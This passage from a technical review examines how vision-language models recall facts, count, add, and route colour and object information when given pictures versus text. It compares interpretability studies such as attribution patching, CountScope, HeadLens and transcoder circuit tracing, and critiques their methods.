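Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, measured the gap in 14 VLMs. They took pictures from Wikipedia and had GPT-4.1 write questions about them, such as who invented the thing in the picture. They kept a question only if the VLM could first identify the picture's main subject, and they collected 1,000 such questions for each model. The original backbone then answered the same questions with the subject's name in place of the picture. If a model had no separate backbone, the VLM itself answered this text version.

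The table gives the percentage of correct answers for ten of the models. The last two columns are from a second run, in which the models had to write a few sentences of reasoning before answering.

| VLM | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
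| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 36 | 31 | 42 | 40 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Without reasoning, 11 of the 14 models did worse with pictures. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B did equally well with both, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did better with pictures than its backbone did with names. Four of the 11 gaps were only two to four points. If a name and a picture gave different results on a fifth of the 1,000 questions, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.4 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gap of two points could therefore easily be due to chance, but the LLaVA models' gaps of 11 to 18 points are too large for chance to explain.

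Comparing a VLM with its original backbone may exaggerate the gap between pictures and names. Training on images also changed the language model's weights, so the VLM may have lost some facts that the backbone could recall. That would lower its score on pictures even if it processed them as well as names. But this loss can't explain the whole gap, because Cohen and colleagues found a similar one in LLaVA-1.5-7B when they gave both the names and the pictures to the VLM.

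### The missing early site

To find out where each model recalls facts, Venhoff and colleagues used attribution patching on 100 questions that it had answered correctly. They added random noise to the embeddings of the name or the picture and measured how far this moved the probabilities of the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They then estimated how much each sublayer (all the attention heads of a layer, or its MLP) contributed to the change. The score of a sublayer at one token is

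a = | Σ_d g_d · (h_d − h′_d) |

Here h is the sublayer's output without noise, h′ is its output with noise, and g is the gradient of the divergence with respect to h′. The sum runs over all entries of the output vector. A high score means that restoring the sublayer's original output should bring the model's prediction much closer to what it was without noise.

In the text-only backbones, scores were high both in the early layers at the name and in the middle-to-late layers at the last token. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the same pattern when given pictures, with the early site at the picture's tokens instead of the name's. In the three LLaVA models, only the later site was active. The examples included only those the model had answered correctly, so LLaVA can evidently recall some facts without the early site, though recall seems to be less reliable without it.

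The earlier paper *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this result. It found that LLaVA-7B relies on the MLPs in layers 1 to 4 for factual questions about pictures, while its text-only counterpart relies on those in layers 4 to 7. But the study left the picture unchanged and replaced the words that refer to it, for example "this building" with "Taj Mahal". It then restored the original activations, one group of layers at a time. Restoring an early layer at those words partly undoes the replacement before it affects later layers. The finding may therefore show that the model needs to process the words "this building", not that its early MLPs recall facts about the building in the picture.

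Basu and colleagues replaced words because noise had worked badly. LLaVA turns a picture into 576 visual tokens, and once all of them were noisy, restoring a few layers rarely brought the answer back. The missing site in LLaVA therefore calls for some caution, although the same noise method found an early site in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Venhoff and colleagues adjusted the noise for each model to produce a divergence of about 2. This took noise six times the normal spread of the embeddings in Qwen2.5-VL, compared with one or two times in the other models. The early site in Qwen2.5-VL might look different with weaker noise.

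### When recognition happens

Venhoff and colleagues attribute the missing site to the model recognizing the subject of a picture only in later layers. To test this, they trained a linear probe at each layer, a simple classifier that predicts the subject from the model's internal vectors. The pictures covered 50 categories from the ImageNet dataset. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, they did well from the earliest layers.

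The probes read the average vector over the question's tokens, so they show when information about the subject reaches the question. The early site, however, is at the picture's tokens, and LLaVA could in principle recognise the subject there long before passing the result on. Telling apart 50 kinds of thing is also easier than recognising one particular person or glacier.

Cohen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to identify the subject of a picture, but replaced the vectors at the visual tokens with those from a second picture. When they did this at any layer up to the 14th, the model always named the subject of the second picture. The answer switched to the subject of the first when they made the replacement at about layer 20 of 32. Any information the question's tokens had taken from the first picture by layer 14 was either too weak to determine the answer or overridden by information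 from the second.

A further experiment froze the vectors at the visual tokens, so that later layers could use them but not change them. When the vectors were frozen at the decoder's input, LLaVA-MORE still identified almost half of its subjects with one image encoder and over 30 percent with another. For these pictures, the encoder's output already contained enough information to identify the subject.

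If late recognition were the only problem, the gap should be smaller for subjects that LLaVA-MORE can identify early. The next table compares two groups of subjects. The model still identified one group when the vectors were frozen from one of the first five layers, while the other group needed more processing.

| Image encoder | Identification | Correct from name | Correct from picture | Gap in points | Picture score as share of name score |
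|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Early | 44.2% | 26.0% | 18.2 | 59% |
| CLIP | Late | 34.7% | 19.2% | 15.4 | 55% |
| SigLIP | Early | 41.7% | 23.4% | 18.3 | 56% |
| SigLIP | Late | 33.8% | 16.8% | 17.0 | 50% |

The gap in points between the score from the name and the score from the picture is slightly larger for subjects the model identifies early. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't make use of early identification. But the model also scores higher on these subjects when given the name, which leaves more room for a drop, and its score from the picture is a slightly larger share of that higher score. Early identification may therefore help a little, but a large gap remains.

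One possible reason is that a vector can contain information in a form that the early MLPs can't use. Those MLPs learned to respond to names. If the encoder represents Rodman's face very differently from his name, they may add nothing about him, even though later layers can identify him. The form of the representation would then matter as much as the timing.

Cohen and colleagues instead suggest that too few layers remain after recognition. If so, adding layers at the end should help, whereas it should not if the facts are stored in early layers that processing has already passed. LLaVA-1.6-34B did have a smaller gap than the 7B model, at 12.1 points compared with 17.7, but the two models also differ in size, backbone and training, so this doesn't show which explanation is right. Ashok and colleagues found that LLaVA's wrong answers typically gained most of their probability after layer 25,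 and its right answers between layers 15 and 25, which is compatible with both explanations.

### Supplying what the model missed

Venhoff and colleagues tested whether LLaVA fails because its early MLPs don't supply the facts. For each of the three LLaVA models, they used 100 questions that the backbone had answered correctly from the name but the VLM had answered incorrectly from the picture. They ran the backbone on the name, saved the output of its early MLPs, and copied this into the VLM while it processed the picture. This corrected 35 percent of the answers on average.

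A picture has no token that corresponds to "Rodman", so the researchers also had to choose where to insert the saved outputs. They used gradients to estimate which position would move the VLM's prediction furthest towards the backbone's, and inserted the outputs there. The same procedure with random positions corrected 16 percent. Back-patching, which copies the VLM's own later image representations into earlier layers, corrected 13 percent.

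This is the best causal evidence that the LLaVA models lack something the early MLPs normally provide. However, the comparison with random positions somewhat favours this conclusion, because the researchers used the backbone's answer, which was correct on all of these questions, to help choose the position, and they reported the best of several ranges of layers. A stricter control would choose positions in the same way but insert MLP outputs for a different person. The experiment also inserts the result of enrichment rather than a better representation of the picture, so it shows that LLaVA's later layers can use the missing facts, but not that its early MLPs would have produced them if it had recognised the subject sooner.

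Back-patching should test the effect of earlier recognition more directly, but its poor result is hard to interpret because of the layers chosen. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the researchers copied representations from layers 6–16 into layers 1–11. If the model is still identifying the subject up to about layer 20, many of these representations may not contain its identity yet. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, they copied representations from layers 27–37 into layers 13–23, probably too late for the early MLPs to use them. Nikankin and colleagues, who also saw little benefit from back-patching on factual recall, suggest but haven't tested that the model may need more processing at the question's tokens to identify the subject.

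Chain-of-thought prompting is another way around the problem. The model describes the picture and names its subject before answering. Once it has written "Dennis Rodman", the early MLPs can process the name in the text as usual. LLaVA-1.5-13B improved by nine points with pictures, while its backbone improved by one with names. Pixtral-12B overtook its backbone. But LLaVA-MORE and its backbone both gained five points, so the gap stayed the same, and LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse.

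These results fit the two-step account, but other explanations could fit them too. Gemma-3-12B uses the early site and has no gap to close, yet reasoning still raised its score by six points with pictures and one with names. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points, far more than its original two-point gap. Reasoning must also help in some other way, perhaps because the prompt for pictures asked for a description and a slightly longer explanation.

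*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that reason at length before answering. Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B were each given 1,257 questions. On average, the models misidentified the subject in 76.3 percent of their errors, and they answered 84.9 percent of those questions correctly when given the subject's name. Naming the subject would therefore fix roughly 65 percent of all errors. At most about a quarter of the errors could come from failing to connect a correctly recognised subject with known facts, and some of those are probably gaps in knowledge.

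For models that write out their reasoning, the first step is now the main difficulty. Text can also help with this step. Min and colleagues took reasoning that had led to a wrong identification and inserted a distinctive detail, such as the keys beside Saint Peter in a painting, just before the model's first wrong guess. This raised the rate of correct identification by 13.3 points, compared with 2.1 for a general description of the picture. The model seems to recognise some subjects partly by recalling what it associates with a written clue. The researchers didn't examine the models' internals, so it is unknown whether these newer models use the early site when they answer without reasoning.

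### Shared layers, different neurons

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that Gemma-3-12B uses a similar pathway for names and pictures. Nikankin and colleagues studied the same model and found largely separate circuits, with almost no overlap at the data positions, where the early site is. Both results can be correct because the two studies measured different things.

| | Venhoff and colleagues | Nikankin and colleagues |
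|---|---|---|
| Unit | A whole attention or MLP sublayer | A single head or neuron |
| Altered input | The same name or picture with noise | Another name or picture with a different answer |
| Effect measured | Change in the probabilities of all next tokens | Change in the logit difference between two answers |
| Recognition errors | Excluded | No filter described |
| Gemma-3-12B, name / picture | 40% / 40% | 80.7% / 66.5% |

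The size of the unit is probably the most important difference. An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so its attribution score can be written as

a = | Σ_n (g · w_n)(z_n − z′_n) |

where w_n is the output vector of neuron n, and z_n and z′_n are its activations without and with noise. Each term of the sum is the contribution of one neuron. Here is an invented example with four neurons:

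| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Score of the sublayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Picture | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The sublayer is equally important for the name and the picture, but their circuits share no neurons. Even unrelated circuits can look identical when compared by layer. If two circuits each contained a random 5 percent of the neurons in every layer, their IoU would be about 0.03 when counting neurons and 1 when counting layers. The match between the two sites is still informative, because the LLaVA models show that a VLM can lack one of them. But it shows only that names and pictures depend on the same region of the network.

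Comparing single neurons can also understate reuse. Neurons that hold facts about Rodman may have no role in recalling facts about the Eiffel Tower, and most of the photographs in Nikankin and colleagues' data show people and places that don't appear among the names. Some neurons could therefore differ because the subjects differ. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* used the same subjects in both forms and still found an overlap of only about 0.3 between the top neurons for names and pictures in Qwen-VL. However, that study examined only the last token, so it provides no evidence about the early site.

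Noise and counterfactual prompts also identify different components. Noise removes nearly everything the model could learn from a picture, including that it shows an athlete, so a neuron that responds to athletes in general would count as part of the circuit. It wouldn't count if the counterfactual were a photograph of another athlete, because it would respond to both photographs. If names and pictures share these general components more often than the ones that distinguish one athlete from another, noise will make the two pathways look more alike.

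The two studies treat recognition errors differently, which may explain why Gemma 3 has a gap in one and none in the other. If Gemma 3 failed to recognise about 18 percent of Nikankin and colleagues' photographs and answered wrongly every time it failed, its accuracy would fall from 80.7 to about 66 percent, the measured figure. For comparison, Pixtral-12B misidentified about 24 percent of the pictures in Venhoff and colleagues' benchmark. That error rate would lower Pixtral's accuracy in Nikankin and colleagues' study from 83.4 to about 63 percent, but it fell to 45 percent. Either the photographs in that study were harder to recognise, or Pixtral also had trouble recalling facts about people it did recognise.

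No one has tested these explanations by changing one feature of the method at a time. A fairly simple test could use Gemma-3-12B with photographs of the people named in the text prompts, keeping only the photographs the model recognises. Researchers could then score neurons and whole sublayers in the same runs, once with noise and once with counterfactual photographs.

The reason LLaVA differs from the other two models is also uncertain. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that Gemma 3 learned to form usable representations early because its training included images from the start, and that Qwen2.5-VL did so through multimodal training on more than four trillion tokens. But they traced only five models, which differ in their encoders and backbones as well as their training. Tracing one model at several stages of its multimodal training would show whether the early site becomes active for pictures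 and whether the accuracy gap shrinks at the same time.

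## Counting, arithmetic and colour traced step by step

Researchers have mostly traced how models handle counting, arithmetic and questions about coloured shapes in either pictures or text, not both. The closest to a real comparison is in counting, where one team ran the same experiments on lists and pictures but used a different model for each.

### A running count

A model asked to count the items in "apple, apple, apple, apple" could tally the whole list at the last token of the prompt, or it could keep a running count, so that the vector at the third "apple" already encodes a 3. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) looked for a running count using lists of up to nine fruits and pictures of up to nine simple shapes. Their main results for lists come from the text-only model Qwen2.5-7B, and their main results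 for pictures come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Their tool, CountScope, is a second prompt that contains a placeholder and asks how many items there are. The researchers copy one item's vectors from the original prompt into the placeholder, then check which number the model gives. If the third apple's vectors produce the answer "3", those vectors contain the count 3 in a form the model can use. This doesn't show that the model used that count when it answered the original prompt.

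In lists that repeated one word, each item up to the ninth produced its own position with a probability of at least 0.84. In lists of different words, this probability was near 1 for the first three items but only 0.26 for the sixth. In pictures of five identical shapes, the probability ranged from 0.34 to 0.76, and the fourth shape produced a 5 more often than a 4. The model seems to count shapes from left to right and top to bottom, the order in which it receives the visual tokens.

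Copying items between two prompts gives better evidence that the model uses the running count. Suppose the vectors of the last two apples in a list of five replace those of the first two in a list of four. The second list still has four items, but if the model adds one to the count at the previous item, it should continue from 5 and answer "7".

Hasani and colleagues scored such predictions with

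CI = ½ · [ (P*(predicted) − P(predicted)) + (P(original) − P*(original)) ]

where P is the probability of an answer before the copying and P* its probability afterwards. A score of 1 means that the model has switched completely from its original answer to the predicted one.

They also copied the last items of one prompt over the last items of another. When a list of seven ended with the last item of a list of four, the model tended towards 6, the highest running count still in the list. It should have produced a 4 if the final item alone determined the answer. The table gives the scores for both kinds of copying. "Task first" means the instruction to count comes before the data.

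| Items copied | Predicted answer | Lists, task first | Lists, question last | Pictures, task first | Pictures, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last two over first two | Count continues | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Last three over first three | Count continues | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Last two over last two, from a longer list or fuller picture | Highest count | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
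| Last two over last two, from a shorter list or emptier picture | Highest count | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The evidence for a running count is good for pictures and for lists with the task first, but weak for lists with the question last. Those lists are the closer match to an ordinary picture prompt, where the question also follows the data. Their low scores don't necessarily mean that the model counts them in another way. When the researchers copied two items over the first two, the predicted and original answers each had a probability of only about 0.10, so the copying seems mainly to have disrupted the count.

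The running count develops at about the same depth in both models. When Hasani and colleagues copied vectors from only the first few layers and let the model compute the rest, the numbers from 1 to 9 became readable one after another between roughly layers 5 and 16 of 28, with larger numbers needing more layers. We would expect this if each layer can pass the count along by only an item or so, and it could help explain why models miscount long lists.

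The researchers could also shift the count by adding a vector. They subtracted the average vector of all third items from that of all sixth items and added the difference to a third item, which then behaved more like a sixth. For shifts of one to four positions, scores were 0.60 to 0.85 for lists and 0.25 to 0.62 for pictures. A difference vector from lists of fruit also worked on lists of animals. The obvious next test is to add a difference vector from lists to a shape in a picture in the same VLM. If the count moved by the right amount, lists and pictures would share a code for number as well as a similar procedure.

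### Commas and empty background

The formats clearly differ in the role of separators. In lists, the commas hold the count more reliably than the words do. The third comma holds a 4, which is the number of the next item. When Hasani and colleagues replaced every comma's vectors with those of the first comma, the probability of the right answer fell by 0.75 for lists of one repeated word and by 0.97 for mixed lists.

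In pictures, the empty background also carries the count. In the largest pictures, which were ten by ten patches, CountScope recovered the right total with a probability of 0.61 from background patches and 0.42 from the shapes. In pictures of three by three patches, which have little background, the shapes were slightly more informative. The model may use the background as spare positions to store a number, much as it uses commas in text, but no experiment has tested whether the two work in the same way.

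Lines drawn on a picture act a little like separators. Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted correctly in only 10.0 percent of pictures with 10 to 20 shapes, but in 50.4 percent when lines divided the pictures into four regions. Hasani and colleagues think that the model then counts each region separately. They found something similar in lists. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the last apple holds a count of 4, not 6, so the count restarts with each new group.

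The total is also less concentrated in pictures than in lists, where the last item matters most. The region around the last shape in a picture usually carries the total, but nearby shapes carry it too. Every patch can attend to every other within the image encoder, so some of the counting may happen before the visual tokens reach the decoder, which would then have less counting to do than it does for a list.

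The comparison is also limited because it uses two models, and Qwen2.5-VL doesn't always count lists the way Qwen2.5 does. When the question came last, the text-only model gave the correct total for mixed lists with repeats 92.0 percent of the time, and the VLM 40.2 percent. When asked how often one word occurs in a list without repeats, the text-only model scored 57.7 percent and the VLM 100 percent. The VLM was also right on only 30.6 percent of pictures of identical shapes with the question last, so its running count could be noisier in pictures partly because it does that task badly. The experiments make it plausible that models count lists and pictures by a common procedure, in which they count item by item and then use the highest count. They don't show that one model uses this procedure for both, let alone with the same components.

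### How the count of a picture reaches the last token

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, followed the count from the picture to the answer, again in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They made 100 pairs of pictures of black dots, where the two pictures in each pair had different numbers of dots but otherwise the same layout. They patched one group of tokens at one layer at a time and recorded how often the answer switched to the other picture's number.

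Before layer 15, replacing the visual tokens caused the switch. From layer 15 on, the influence of the visual tokens fell quickly while that of the last token rose, peaking at layer 23. Replacing the question tokens had hardly any effect at any layer. The count therefore seems to pass directly from the picture to the last token, mostly between layers 15 and 22. The right number starts to appear among the model's ten most likely answers between layers 19 and 26, and becomes the most likely answer in the last two layers.

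This fits with what Hasani and colleagues found in the same model. The running count is complete up to nine by about layer 16, just as the last token begins to collect it. For lists, only the first half of this account has been traced, and in a different model. *Process then Retrieve* found that adapter models process text earlier than pictures, so a list's count might reach the last token sooner. Che and colleagues traced only pictures.

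They then patched each of the model's 784 attention heads separately and found 43 (5.5 percent) that clearly affected the answer. To see what a head contributes, they used the fact that the outputs of all heads in a layer add up. Their method, HeadLens, takes one head's output, passes it through a transformation trained for that layer, and converts the result into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. They describe four types of head:

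- Visual grounding heads, mostly in layer 1, attend to the objects and pick up simple features such as colour and shape.
- Routing heads, mainly in layers 18 to 24, attend to the picture and write information about its number of objects. For one picture of three dots, the top word for head 23 of layer 19 was the Chinese word for "three".
- Aggregation heads, in late layers, attend less to the picture and gather what earlier heads have written. Head 26 of layer 26 gives only 3 percent of its attention to the picture, but its top word is the right number 55 percent of the time.
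- Two "awareness" heads respond to something other than the exact number. One produces a "1" whenever any object is present, and the other mixes numbers with words such as "difficult" and "impossible".

Routing and aggregation heads overlap. By the criteria in the paper's appendix, a routing head gives more than half of its attention to the picture, and an aggregation head has the right number as its top word more than 10 percent of the time. Head 13 of layer 22 meets both, at 54 and 48 percent. HeadLens learns its transformations by predicting the model's final output, so a head whose top word is the right number doesn't necessarily contribute that number to the answer. The patching result is better evidence that a head affects the answer.

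Aggregation heads are the most likely of the four types to work on lists too, because they depend least on the picture and act at the last token, where Nikankin and colleagues found the most overlap. Routing heads would have to read from words instead of image patches. Patching the same heads in the same model with pairs of lists would test both guesses.

Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B pass the count to the last token the same way Qwen2.5-VL does. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the visual tokens lose their influence, but the last token of the prompt doesn't take over. Che and colleagues suspect that training left this part of the model's circuit underdeveloped. LLaVA-1.5 counted only 24 percent of the dot pictures correctly, compared with 76 percent for Qwen2.5-VL, so it may not have much of a counting circuit.

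There is good evidence that models reuse attention heads across visual tasks. For several such tasks, Che and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over the dataset and ranked the heads by how much this lowered the answer's logit. The top 20 heads for counting shared at least 10 with the top 20 for tasks that require reasoning (an intersection over union of more than 0.33). The heads for counting dots and for counting real objects were also very similar. Training Qwen2.5-VL on 8,000 pictures of dots and polygons raised its accuracy on realistic pictures of objects from 73.5 to 84.8 percent, and on three general tests with pictures by 1.5 points on average. Having the trained model count words in lists would be a simple test of reuse across formats. If it did this better than before training, and a control trained on some other visual task did not improve, counting in pictures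 and counting in text would probably share some circuitry.

### Addition in a picture

To solve "1 + 2" from a picture, a model has to read the symbols, calculate, and produce a number. Many of the attention heads that copy words from text also help read the symbols. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* examined all three steps for pictures in Gemma-3-4B. It analysed learned features instead of neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

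To obtain the features, the researchers trained a transcoder for each layer. A transcoder is a much wider substitute for an MLP that learns to produce the same output from the same input while using only a few of its units at a time:

z = TopK( ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc) )

output = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here x is the input to the MLP, z holds the feature activations, and TopK sets all but the k largest to zero. In this study, each layer has about 164,000 features, and at most 48 are active at any token. The researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the images and texts that activate it most.

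An attribution graph then shows how features influence each other on one prompt. The researchers hold the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed at the values they have on that prompt. The contribution of feature s to a later feature t is then simply

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the weight of the path between them. If a feature for the digit 2 has an activation of 4 and a path weight of 0.2 to a feature for the number 3, it contributes 0.8. Any part of an MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce appears in the graph as a separate error term. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, which gives a circuit small enough to read.

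For the picture of the sum, features for numerals became active in the lower layers, including one for numbers between 0 and 5. Intermediate layers contained features for the result. One responds mainly to charts, near the 3 on an axis, and others respond to groups of three objects. The researchers conclude that the model calculates partly "within visual space". But in the middle and upper layers, they also found a group of mathematical operation features that aren't specific to pictures, and suggest these perform the addition.

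The two interpretations are hard to reconcile. If the general features add the numbers, a visual feature for 3 may be a by-product or a sign that the model has already found the answer. The researchers acknowledge that they often can't tell whether a feature helps with a calculation or represents its result. The distinction is even harder to draw for a sum as easy as 1 + 2, because the model has probably memorised the answer.

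The researchers also report no causal test of the features for addition, including those for 3 and for mathematical operations. The intervention they describe in detail concerns planets. They gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", suppressed the visual features for Mars, and switched on features for Earth that they had found with another picture. The later features and the model's answer changed to Earth, which shows that visual features can control an answer. However, the researchers intervened on the version of the model with transcoders, which only approximates the original.

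They left text arithmetic out of the study. They note that some of their features, such as those for ranges of digits, resemble features that others found in a text-only model, but a resemblance between two models doesn't show that one model uses the same features for both formats. Their tools are well suited to testing this, because the same transcoders process visual and text tokens. Giving the model "1 + 2" as text would show whether the features for operations activate there too, and switching those features off would show whether the image and text answers both depend on them. So far, this research hasn't shown that images and text share any calculation step.

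The same method showed that the model can answer a counting question without counting. Given a picture of a hand with six fingers, it answered "5". The attribution graph contained a direct path from a visual feature for a hand to features for the number 5 and then to the answer, but no feature for six objects. A word list offers no such shortcut, so the model may process a picture and a list with the same right answer quite differently, depending on what the picture shows.

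### Two routes for what the model sees

To report the colour of an object in a picture, a model has to move that information from the visual tokens to the last token. Earlier studies disagreed about the route. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) mentions preliminary evidence that models first summarise a picture in the text tokens, but its own experiments on recognising objects pointed to a direct route. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* suggests that the studies disagreed partly because they used different tasks and partly because they used methods that can change the route.

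The *Pathways* experiments used two pictures with different answers to the same question. The researchers ran Qwen3-VL-4B on the first picture, but in every layer they replaced the question tokens' vectors with those from a run on the second picture. The visual tokens then held the first picture's answer, while the question tokens held the second's. The table shows which answer the model gave.

| Question | Pictures | Answer from the question's tokens | Answer from the visual tokens |
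|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is it? | Synthetic | 0% | 100% |
| Which object is it? | Natural | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Where is one object relative to another? | Synthetic | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Where is one object relative to another? | Natural | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Where in the picture is the object? | Synthetic | 0% | 100% |
| Where in the picture is the object? | Natural | 89.9% | 10.1% |

The model read objects directly from the visual tokens but took spatial relations from the question's tokens. It took the position of a single object from the visual tokens in simple drawings but mostly from the question's tokens in photographs, perhaps because it first has to find the right object in a cluttered scene. When the prompt listed the possible answers, information about the object also started to pass through the question's tokens. Rewording the question did not change the main route.

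A route that a model doesn't normally use can still work. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the visual tokens, accuracy hardly changed on any task, including object recognition. They also replaced the picture with noise and gave the question's tokens the vectors they had with the original picture. The model still picked the right answer in at least 82 percent of cases on every task. The question's tokens therefore contain the name of the object even when the model normally reads it elsewhere. This means a model may normally use a route even if blocking it hardly changes accuracy.

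This makes the swaps between text and image circuits harder to interpret. If a picture's answer travels directly to the last token, the question's tokens contribute little, so replacing the query sub-circuit, even with a random one, should do little harm. A swap that scores close to the intact circuit is therefore evidence of shared circuitry only where a random replacement scores much worse. Counting may be a task where the answer bypasses the question's tokens, since Che and colleagues found that those tokens carry almost none of the count.

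There is little direct evidence on colour. The synthetic pictures in *Pathways* contain coloured shapes, but none of the questions has a colour as its answer. *Pathways* cites an experiment with the question "What is the colour of the square to the left of the green square?", in which the last token could get the answer directly from the visual tokens. In Nikankin and colleagues' task, the model must name the colour of, say, the third object from the left. This may need both routes, one to identify the object and the other to get its colour. Che and colleagues found that the most important heads for naming colours in pictures overlap very little with those for other visual tasks, so naming a colour may depend on a few specialised heads.

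All of these experiments used pictures, so they don't show which route the model takes when the colours are in a written list. The same two routes are available there, directly from the list or indirectly through the question. The model could use the direct route for a list and the indirect one for a crowded scene, or change route with the prompt in both formats. Comparing circuits from a single prompt template, as Nikankin and colleagues did, could make a change of route look like a difference between text and images.

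### Linking colours to objects in text

To answer a question about coloured shapes described in text, a model must track which colour belongs to which shape. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing to Generalize* that training on pictures can change how a model does this, even when the input contains only text.

In their task, a prompt might describe a red circle and a green triangle, then state that the circle goes with item A and the triangle with item B. The model gets the word "red" and has to answer "item A". It can link the two by position, since both belong to the first shape, or by content, going from red to circle and from circle to item A. The position shortcut tends to fail on longer lists.

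The researchers trained a 12-layer decoder on text prompts with up to eight shapes. It solved these perfectly but averaged 37.2 percent on text prompts with more than eight. They then trained the same decoder on the same task with pictures of the shapes instead of descriptions, and finally on a mixture that was 80 percent text. Although it never saw more than eight shapes in training, its average on text prompts with more than eight rose to 69.5 percent.

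To test whether the model linked items by position or by content, Buzeta and colleagues made pairs of prompts in which the two methods give different answers, and copied activations from one run into the other. Before training on pictures, the decoder relied almost entirely on position in its last layer. Afterwards it relied mainly on content, even when text prompts returned to the training data. The researchers' explanation is that linking by position stops working because a shape's place in a picture doesn't reliably match an order of tokens.

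Part of the improvement comes from exposure to longer inputs, since a picture adds many tokens to a prompt. When the researchers trained the text-only decoder with meaningless tokens between the shapes, its average on longer prompts rose to 57.5 percent. That increase is about 63 percent of the gain from pictures. The remaining difference of 12 points is only about 1.6 times its standard error, if we treat the groups of runs as independent. But with the extra tokens in both conditions, the decoder trained on pictures scored 83.6 percent, 26 points more than the one trained on text alone, and that difference is much harder to attribute to chance.

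Larger models show a similar but mostly smaller shift. The ratio of reliance on content to reliance on position rose from 1.22 in Qwen2.5 to 1.28 in Qwen2.5-VL, and from 1.82 in Qwen3 to 2.46 in Qwen3-VL. The VLMs differ from their text-only counterparts in more than their exposure to images, so other parts of their training may have contributed.

This is a different kind of sharing from the overlap of two circuits. Learning the task from pictures changed how the decoder links items in text, so the two formats must depend on some of the same weights. These interventions used text prompts, so they don't show whether the model uses the same heads and neurons to link colours and shapes in a picture. It is also unclear how far the result applies to Nikankin and colleagues' colour task. A question about the third object from the left specifies a position, so the shortcut that training on pictures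 discouraged would be the right way to answer it from a list.

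## When image and text representations converge

When a model counts the trees in a list and in a picture, it starts from very different vectors but, if it is right both times, ends with the same answer. Its vectors for the two formats may become similar somewhere in between. Researchers have looked for that point by comparing the vectors directly, but they disagree about how early it comes and whether image tokens ever fully reach it.

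### Similarity layer by layer

Nikankin and colleagues measured how similar a picture is to its matching text in each layer of the decoder. For every image token, they calculated the cosine similarity to each token of the text data in the same layer and kept only the highest value. They then averaged these values over all image tokens:

S = (1/N) Σ_i max_j cos(v_i, t_j)

Here v_i is the vector of image token i, t_j is the vector of text token j, and N is the number of image tokens. In Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Gemma 3, the score rises with depth, at a different rate in each model. The researchers note that it becomes high only in late layers, after the information in the picture has moved to later tokens. This gave them the idea of copying image vectors from late layers back into earlier ones.

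Taking a maximum avoids having to match patches with words, but it hides which word each patch resembles. The next table gives an invented example with two patches.

| Image token | Similarity to "tree" | Similarity to "cup" | Similarity to a comma | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of a tree, middle layer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Patch of a cup, middle layer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Patch of a tree, late layer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
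| Patch of a cup, late layer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The score rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but in the late layer both patches are closest to the comma and no longer distinguish a tree from a cup. The score can also be high even when some words in the text resemble no patch.

Shukor and Cord compared several measures of similarity between image tokens and caption tokens in their frozen language models. The highest and median similarity rose across layers. In models with a separate mapping module for each dataset, the average and lowest similarity did not show this pattern. They conclude that not all image, video or audio tokens align with text, and that perhaps not all of them should.

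The measure also needs a baseline from mismatched pairs. Taking the maximum adds little similarity by chance, since the best of 20 random directions in a space of 3,000 dimensions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 to a given vector. But a model's vectors are not random. If the vectors for all tokens move towards a common direction in late layers, those for a picture of trees will become more similar to those for a list of cars as well as a list of trees. Only the difference between matching and mismatched pairs would show that the model represents the same content similarly.

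### One vector for a task

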